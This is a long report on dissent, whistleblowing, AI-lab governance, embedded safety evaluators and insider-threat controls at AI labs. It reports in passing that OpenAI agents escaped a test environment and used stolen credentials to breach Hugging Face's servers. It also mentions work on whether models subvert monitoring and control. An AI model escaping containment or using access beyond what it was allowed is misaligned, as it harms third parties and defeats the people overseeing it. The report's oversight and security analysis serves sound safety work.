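In 2013, Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret documents from the US National Security Agency. He said he had raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors, and that the law did not protect contractors like him. The agency said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked about legal authorities. Intelligence contractors did have weak protection, but better protection might not have changed his mind, because many of the officials he could have reported to had approved the programs he objected to.

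### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Many organizations try to get the benefits of disagreement by asking someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared groups in which one person really disagreed with the majority to groups in which someone played devil's advocate, using three versions of the role. Groups with a real dissenter thought of more solutions, and better ones, than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. In a related experiment, Nemeth's team found signs that a devil's advocate led people to think up more arguments for what they already believed.

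These were small laboratory groups working on short tasks, and other researchers have found more value in appointing a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's unchallenged advice. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that groups of employees and managers chose less one-sided reading before a decision when their members really disagreed. An appointed critic also helped, but less. So a lab that can't find a real dissenter should still appoint a critic, but it shouldn't expect the critic to help as much.

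A real dissenter also makes it easier for the next person to speak. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave obviously wrong answers about the length of lines. When one other person in the room answered correctly, participants gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue. Only 10% of the real volunteers then gave the maximum shock, compared with 65% in the standard version.

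A manager can easily appoint a devil's advocate, but she can't make anyone sincerely believe that a release is a mistake. She can only avoid driving away someone who does. This makes the researcher who refused to help identify protesters valuable even to colleagues who think she is wrong.

### What happens to people who report

For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports that employees of American public companies had made through one large provider of hotlines and reporting websites. Companies with more reports had less legal trouble, contrary to what a manager might assume. Those whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

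The reports may have let managers fix problems before anyone sued. But employees probably also report more when they trust their managers, and trustworthy managers get sued less anyway. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but it does give a board good reason to worry if its hotline receives no reports.

Insiders can also reveal misconduct that auditors and regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

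Many of those employees suffered for it. Estimates of how often whistleblowers face retaliation vary widely, mostly because researchers have asked different people about different things.

| Source | Whom it covers | Share reporting retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds, 1996–2004 | 82% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 survey | US employees who reported any misconduct | 79% |
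| US Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 survey | Federal employees who thought others had identified them as the source | About a third |
| A. J. Brown's Australian study, 2008 | Public servants who reported wrongdoing | 22% |

The first figure counts people who said their employer fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. It comes from famous scandals, where the companies had the most to lose. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit research group, also counts milder treatment, and its American figure was only 44% three years earlier, so the 79% may partly reflect how or when it asked. The two government surveys cover people with more job security than most private employees.

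All four rely on whistleblowers' own accounts of how they were treated, and some may have blamed retaliation for a dismissal they would have faced anyway. Even so, it is reasonable for an employee at an AI lab to fear retaliation. If the lowest figure applied to her, she would have more than a one in five chance of facing it.

Anonymous reporting helps less on small teams. If only eight people have seen a test result, one of them must have written any report that mentions it, and the manager can probably guess who.

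### What the companies promise

In June 2024, a month after the news of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using such agreements, to tolerate criticism, and to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

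This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed. An engineer who expects disaster within months might give the board only a week to act. But a company that rejects the request entirely is asking employees to stay silent whatever the board does.

Some companies have moved toward the other requests in their policies. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it tells employees they may go to regulators and offers an anonymous hotline. That month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep a channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

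*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance, which covers internal challenge, audits, board oversight and risk culture, was 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

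A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its competitors would have scored 75%, so these commitments are not unrealistic. However, the scores measure only what companies have written down, and may not reflect whether a lab's chief executive reads complaints or its employees trust the hotline.

### What the law protects

The law may help an employee who doubts her company's promises, but how much depends on her job, where she works and whom she tells.

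| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Proposed US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, and serious dangers to the public |
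| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside with power over them or power to investigate | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, Congress, or someone inside with authority |
| Main gap | Most staff, and all contractors | Dangers that break no rule, and most staff outside Europe | Depends on Congress |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The largest must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief their directors every quarter. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. An employee could therefore report a broken safety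 promise as illegal, but she will struggle to show that it was broken if the promise was vague.

SB 53 would almost certainly protect the members of the biological weapons team. It might not protect an engineer who maintains the lab's servers and happens to see their results, because assessing such risks is not his job. A catastrophic risk also has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of people to harm themselves in separate conversations would probably not qualify. An older California law protects employees much more broadly, but it covers only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what people fear from AI is legal.

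The EU approach avoids some of these limits. From August 2, 2026, the AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. A whistleblower can also go public and keep this protection if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. That comes close to what the 13 employees asked for in their letter.

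In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports. An engineer in San Francisco can use it, but European law will do little to protect her if her American employer fires her. The Act's coverage of models that a company uses only internally is also disputed, and a dangerous model may spend months in internal use.

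Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would let whistleblowers who suffered retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and later sue in federal court. Those who win could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Companies could not make employees sign these rights away. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

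None of these laws gives whistleblowers a general right to disclose information to a journalist or a private safety researcher. Lawmakers have a reason to prefer disclosure to an attorney general, who can keep the information confidential, over disclosure to a newspaper, whose purpose is to publish. But many officials lack the expertise to evaluate a claim about a model's training, and most people who have it work for AI companies or for the small organizations that test those companies' models.

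### Reviewers inside the building

AI companies have recently started to let some of those testers work inside the company. Outside evaluators used to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, citing an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which evaluates models, points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than outside tests would have taken place.

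Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to Dmytro Syzov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

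OpenAI announced its own program on November 16. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms vary by assessor and are narrower than Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception |
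| What the company can remove | Information in preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the reviewer disclose the effect of removals? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notable limit | Anthropic can end the arrangement | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Can't publish results about models used only internally |

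*Terms as described by Syzov, Apollo Research, Transluce and Mowshowitz.*

The OpenAI terms disappointed people who remembered Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access." Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program, which no law required, but calls it a retreat from Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

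MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

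MPR News reports that if someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a concern therefore can't use the team as a confidential channel. The assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and they may still discover on their own what the employee would have told them.

The right to disclose removals already matters. On November 5, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms for that report let Anthropic remove any non-public information, a broader category than those in its October announcement. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not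 want confidential information to speed up other developers.

That reason may well be sound, because a detailed account of how to build better AI faster would help every competitor. Readers still have to take METR's word for its conclusions, but they at least know this, whereas the release committee that read the manager's edited report thought it was complete.

Transluce has negotiated a partial solution to this problem. The public will see a redacted report, but the full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A manager could not hide an unfavorable result from the committee once Transluce had seen it. The arrangement still depends on the committee acting on such a result, and the public may never learn whether it did.

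### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In the United States, those examiners can demand any document, and their agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. METR has none of these powers and can't force Anthropic to do anything. It does publish its findings, though, while American bank examiners usually keep theirs secret.

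Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center where some lab employees also have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant would normally be disqualified from auditing people she had lived with or dated. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and only as much authority as Anthropic allows it.

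Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. These mainly financial criteria for independence don't cover friendship or a shared belief about what AI will do to the world. A reviewer from the same social circle as the staff has heard the same arguments they have, so she adds less to a closed group than a stranger would. But she is probably better at the job, because few people can spot a misleading evaluation of a new model, and most of them know each other. An employee may also find it easier to confide in someone she already trusts.

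Bank supervision shows that legal power doesn't prevent this problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not foreseen the financial crisis. He described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Three years later the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She had concluded that Goldman lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed denied that it fired her for this reason, and a judge threw out her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and journalists published extracts in 2014. They found much the same deference that Beim had described.

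An outside reviewer may need protection from her own employer as well as from the company she reviews. If a METR researcher wrote a harsh report that might end METR's access to Anthropic, her managers would have a reason to soften it, even if Anthropic never asked them to.

Better evidence comes from American banking, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared their ratings in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) and found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy. They found no support for the popular explanation that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them, so capture may come more from sympathy with people nearby than from ambition.

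AI labs could alternate reviewers in the same way. If METR and a group with no ties to METR's social circle examined the same safety claim in turn, outsiders could learn something from a persistent difference between their reports that they could not learn from either report alone. Regularly rotating the individual reviewers would also help, though each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works.

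### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when OpenAI asked it to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1.

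OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and stressed that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers. It gave no details and did not connect the firings to METR or to the break-in.

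The researchers have given more detail about their own cases. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. Both accounts appear in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

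On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information about the company's Astra model to the press and argue that they followed the working norms of the time. They add that if conduct that was normal one month leads to sudden dismissal the next, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed.

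Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, and the two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have had a clear written policy that the three broke, while most of their colleagues also broke it because they could not do their work otherwise. In that case both sides could be sincere. A rule that everybody breaks is especially dangerous for dissenters, because a manager can enforce it against whomever she likes and truthfully cite the violation.

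Employers rarely discuss dismissals in detail, and OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the sensitive information or risking a lawsuit. People who believe they are working on safety can still mishandle secrets, as did the engineer who copied model files to a private drive. A company that never fired anyone from a safety team for this would be giving that team an exemption no other team has.

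The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which is one of the four assessors. The access it granted in November is more limited than Altman had promised, but this does not show that the dismissals contributed to the limits.

### Confidentiality and the duty to warn

Someone in Korbak's position could face two duties at once. In an invented example, a lab has hired outside reviewers to find out why its monitoring missed a dangerous act by one of its models. A researcher on the case knows that the monitor missed it because it can't read a certain kind of internal record. Explaining this would reveal how the newest model works, which a competitor or hacker could exploit, and may break her confidentiality agreement. But if she keeps quiet, the reviewers may tell the public that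 the problem is solved.

The law gives little protection to a lab employee who reports a danger to an outside reviewer. SB 53 would protect her if she told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but its list of protected recipients does not include private nonprofits, even one her company has invited in to look for such dangers. She could lose her job for telling that nonprofit what she knows.

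She can respect both duties, at least at first. She can ask in writing for permission to share the record. If her manager refuses, she can tell the reviewers that something relevant exists and that she may not describe it, provided her agreement allows this. Reviewers who have the right to disclose the limits of their access can then report that the company withheld evidence. If she believes people are in danger and the company still does nothing, she can take the details to the attorney general. Each step exposes less than giving the record to a reviewer without permission, and much less than giving it to a newspaper.

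This takes time, and a frightened person may think there is no time. The company can shorten the wait by naming someone who must answer such requests within a day. It can also decide beforehand that employees may discuss with the reviewers anything they can open with their own accounts. OpenAI's list of approved employees, which its critics dislike, has the advantage that a researcher on it knows that talking to Apollo is allowed. Korbak apparently could not be sure of this with METR. The company could keep that advantage and still let everyone else approach the reviewers in private.

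A lab that suspects a leak has to act quickly, but it doesn't have to fire anyone right away. It can suspend the person's access the same afternoon, keep paying them, and decide on dismissal after someone outside the chain of command has read the evidence. For a member of a safety team, the reviewer could be a board committee. The committee could then tell staff, without revealing the secret, whether the person had broken a written rule, whether others had done the same without punishment, and whether a safety concern had played any part.

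OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, to which the three researchers addressed their letter, could still make a finding about what they did. If it found that the researchers had sold secrets or read private email out of curiosity, their former colleagues could stop worrying about their own conversations with METR. The company would have to rewrite the rule or apologize if the committee found that the three had done what everyone did. Without a finding, a cautious employee will probably share less with the reviewers than she is allowed to, and the reviewers won't know what she left out.

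## Access limits and the problem of watching staff

A lab that suspends an employee after a leak is responding to harm already done. To prevent harm, it can limit what any one employee can do, or try to predict who might cause it. Limits work even if nobody knows who is dangerous. Prediction is much harder, because very few employees would ever act, and they resemble many others who never would.

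### What access limits do

Banks and armies used the main methods long before AI companies did. *Least access* means employees can reach only the systems their current work requires, and lose that access when the work ends. *Two-person approval* stops anyone from taking a sensitive step, such as copying a model, until someone else agrees. *Separation of duties* divides a task so nobody controls all of it. For example, the person who pays a company's bills doesn't also audit its accounts.

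These methods work equally well whether an employee wants to save humanity or sell the files. They also bind a chief executive who has decided to hide the model from a regulator, even though the security department would hardly dare to investigate one. Two-person approval also weakens the unilateralist's curse, because one person can no longer act alone on a mistaken judgment.

Suppose that two of a lab's 5,000 employees would steal its best model if they could. If 500 employees can copy the model, and the lab picked them without knowing who was dangerous, there is a 19% chance that they include at least one of the two. If only 20 can copy it, the chance is 0.8%. The real chances would be somewhat higher, because a person planning a theft may apply for a job with the right access. But cutting access from 500 people to 20 still makes theft much less likely, and the lab can do it without learning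 anything about either person.

### Protecting model weights

The policy research organization RAND (2024) detailed how a lab could apply these ideas to its model weights. It interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security. The third is the lowest designed to stop insiders.

At that level, no more than 20 people could make copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. At least two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code, and the software would have no override. Researchers could still run their own experiments on the model, but through a connection that limits how much data can leave.

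RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each researcher. Some models take up 1,000 gigabytes, so someone using the whole allowance to smuggle out the weights would need about 83 years. A compressed or partial copy could work almost as well, and RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. If it were ten times smaller, one person would need a little over eight years, and 50 people working together would need two months.

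The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Some of those drawbacks would affect safety work. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, gives users full access to the weights, so using it would break the proposed rules. A lab that enforced the rules without providing a substitute would slow down the people looking for hidden dangers in its models.

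In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 experts and concluded that organizations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it. They expect labs to take more than five years to reach RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

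*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's February 2026 acknowledgment that its defenses were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders. The paper recommends that labs tell regulators, in confidence, how many people have each kind of access, including access to model versions with weaker safety filters. A regulator can check these numbers much more easily than a lab's assurance that its employees are trustworthy.

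### Where the limits stop working

An engineer can easily remember how her company trained a model, though nobody can memorize the model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable methods can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Access limits do little to prevent such leaks once someone knows the method.

Two-person approval fails if the second person always says yes, as a like-minded teammate might, so the approver should come from another team. An approver may also be afraid to refuse the chief executive. RAND recommends that labs with stronger security tell employees how to go outside the company, for instance to the FBI, to report suspicious access that involves a senior official.

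AI agents create another weakness, because an engineer who directs several of them could have one write a code change and another approve it. The approver should therefore be a person the engineer doesn't control. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies report how much AI-written code goes into use without human review.

In 2009, the CIA released a secret analysis of North Korea to only 95 analysts, and a reporter published some of its contents the same day. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how investigators compared door records, phone calls and emails until they identified one of the 95, Stephen Kim, who later pleaded guilty. Limiting access did not keep the information from leaking, but it helped investigators find him.

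A short access list would make a whistleblower just as easy to find, and fewer people could notice that a manager had misreported a test result. A lab should therefore share the evidence about a model's dangers more widely than the model itself. It can let 20 people copy the weights and let hundreds read the safety tests, with any details that would help someone build a weapon removed.

RAND's rules are meant to prevent the theft of weights, so they would not have stopped the manager who hid a test result. To prevent such concealment, the lab needs separation of duties, with testers reporting directly to the release committee.

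### Trying to find the dangerous person

A lab could test its employees to find the two who would act, instead of limiting everyone's access. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless ones, which is probably better than any real test of this kind. Among 5,000 employees, it would flag about 250 harmless people and about two dangerous ones. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would be dangerous.

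| Test | Innocent people flagged | Guilty people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 5% | 250 | 1.8 | 0.7% |
| Same, but a person must fail two independent tests | 12 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |

*Average results for 5,000 employees, two of whom would act. Each test catches 90% of dangerous people.*

A second test helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. A loyalty questionnaire followed by a loyalty interview would probably flag many of the same innocent people. Repeating a test also adds mistakes. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to sensitive systems. If each round wrongly flagged a random 5% of innocent people, about 40% of them would come under suspicion at least once within five years.

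The lab also couldn't find out how good its test was. To measure whether a test catches 90% of dangerous employees, researchers would need records of many such people, and a typical lab has had few or none.

Some checks avoid most of these problems because they look for facts instead of predicting what someone will do. For example, a lab can confirm an applicant's identity. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technology jobs in the United States. A lab can also monitor its files instead of its staff. RAND suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where nobody has a reason to open it. Hardly anyone would open it innocently, so an alarm is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a flag on a personality test. But many experts doubt that such traps work.

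### What motivates spies

The best long-run evidence about insiders with dangerous secrets comes from espionage cases. Herbig studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses after 1947 and used public sources to identify each person's only or main motive.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
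| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

*Number of people, from Herbig.*

In the most recent group, divided loyalties were almost as common a motive as money. This category includes both attachment to another country and commitment to an ideology such as communism, so the figures don't show how many people acted on a moral or political theory. The rise may also partly reflect what Herbig counted, since the later cases include more leaks and export violations. Of the 67 people, 45 had more than one motive, so choosing the main one is a matter of judgment.

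Herbig includes one leaker whose reasons resemble the argument from enormous stakes. Shamai Leibowitz, who worked for the FBI, gave a blogger about 200 pages of secret transcripts of conversations inside the Israeli embassy in Washington because he was afraid that Israel would attack Iran's nuclear facilities. He pleaded guilty in 2009 and later told the judge that he had let "idealism and misguided patriotism" get ahead of him.

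Checking employees' debts would probably not identify someone like Leibowitz, but the data don't support checking their ideals instead. As with the engineers among violent extremists, we can't tell how likely an idealist is to become an offender from the share of offenders who were idealists.

### Support from the employer

Many offenders had a grievance, which an employer can do something about. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) surveyed people responsible for insider threat programs and found less deliberate misbehavior in organizations whose employees felt that their employer valued them, cared about their well-being and treated them fairly.

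The survey was exploratory, and Moore and colleagues do not claim that support caused the better behavior. An organization with little misconduct may find it easier to be generous, and a respondent who likes the organization may rate everything about it favorably. The researchers also examined three well-known insider incidents and found that support had been low, though not extremely low.

The link could plausibly be causal. According to *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, most people behind insider incidents started out loyal, and some turned against their employer after it handled a stressful period badly. Heavy monitoring can make this worse, since people resent losing their freedom and privacy. The article still describes monitoring as necessary, but recommends combining controls with fair treatment, for example by pairing penalties with a confidential way to appeal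 them.

Treating employees well is a limited safeguard against radicalization through moral reasoning. An engineer who likes his managers may still believe that their product will kill everyone. The manager who hid the test result may have felt very well supported, and research on unethical pro-organizational behavior suggests that employees who feel they owe the company something may be more willing to break rules for its benefit.

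### What the law allows

American employers have wide freedom to monitor company computers, but what they must disclose varies by state. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) report in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* that New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell employees about electronic monitoring. A Maine law enacted in 2026 also requires employers to disclose monitoring in job interviews. Illinois, New York and Maine protect employees who refuse to open their personal accounts to an employer. A federal court in New York found that an employer had broken the law by reading an employee's personal email without permission.

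California, where several leading labs are headquartered, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. A lab there could face a lawsuit if it punished someone for joining a lawful campaign to pause AI.

European regulators have imposed large fines on companies for how they monitored staff. H&M had to pay about €35 million after managers in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems. The notes came to light when the files accidentally became visible across the company. France fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million for excessively monitoring workers through the handheld scanners they used to process packages.

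In the scanner case, an organization collected data for one purpose and used it for another, which privacy scholars call secondary use. AI labs could easily do the same. A lab might record employees' conversations with its internal AI assistant to catch people stealing code, and an angry executive might then use those records to find out who had asked how whistleblower protection works.

Gelman and colleagues recommend that monitoring software track only work-related behavior and exclude personality traits and personal activities. They also warn that collecting too much data can hide real threats, because security staff overlook alerts when there are too many. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, propose adapting government background checks for people with access to the most sensitive AI systems. Such checks can cover finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social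 media. Their experts ranked this idea tenth for cost-effectiveness, and it did not make their list of the ten top priorities.

Checks on foreign contacts and unexplained money have a clear purpose, since foreign governments recruit employees of AI companies. But reviewing mental health treatment could backfire, because an engineer may avoid seeing a therapist if she thinks she might lose access to her work as a result. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict vetting can slow research and drive away talented people.

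### When someone has made a threat

An investigation is more likely to find a real danger when it starts with something specific an employee has said or done. Suppose one of the two dangerous employees tells a friend what he is planning, and nine harmless people say something similar in anger. If all ten are investigated, one in ten will be dangerous, compared with about one in 140 of the people flagged by the test.

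*Threat assessment* is a method for investigating such cases. Police and psychologists developed it to protect public figures and later adapted it for schools and workplaces. Investigators try to find out whether the person has chosen a target, obtained the means to attack it or recently suffered a serious loss. Depending on what they find, the response can range from a conversation or counseling to pausing the person's access or calling the police.

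The investigators shouldn't wait for someone to threaten a victim directly. In the 1990s the US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or nearly attacked prominent Americans since 1949. Fewer than a tenth had sent a threat to the target or the police, though many had given some hint to other people. According to a Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of stealing information. But the report looked only at convictions, and colleagues may have noticed the same behavior in many people who stole nothing.

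Evidence that threat assessment prevents violence is limited. In a randomized trial in 40 Virginia schools, published in 2012, students who made threats were more likely to get counseling and less likely to get a long suspension if their school used threat assessment. The trial was too small to show whether it prevented attacks, which are very rare. Still, it suggests organizations can take threats seriously without automatically expelling people. That matters at a lab, where colleagues may not report a worried friend if they expect him to lose his job.

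A lab needs to distinguish threats from opinions. An employee who argues over lunch that sabotage would be justified is only expressing an opinion. If he adds that he has found a way around two-person approval and will use it on Friday, the lab should pause his access that afternoon. Investigators should not report to a manager he has criticized, and they should look as carefully for evidence that he is harmless as for evidence that he is dangerous.

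### How screening for beliefs catches safety critics

Someone designing a test for dangerous beliefs would probably look for fear of human extinction, strong moral conviction, distrust of the company's leaders and contact with outside critics. Many people who work in AI safety fit this description. A test that treated concern about severe risks from AI as a warning sign could have flagged most of the researchers in the interview study described earlier.

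The researcher who refused to help identify protesters would also do badly. If the company restricted her access because of this, her colleagues would learn to keep their objections to themselves. The security department would then know less about what employees think, and managers would hear fewer warnings about dangerous products.

The same test would probably clear the manager who hid a dangerous result, because she trusts the company's leaders, believes in its mission and has no contact with its critics. A lab looking for disloyal employees has little reason to suspect someone who breaks the rules to help it win.
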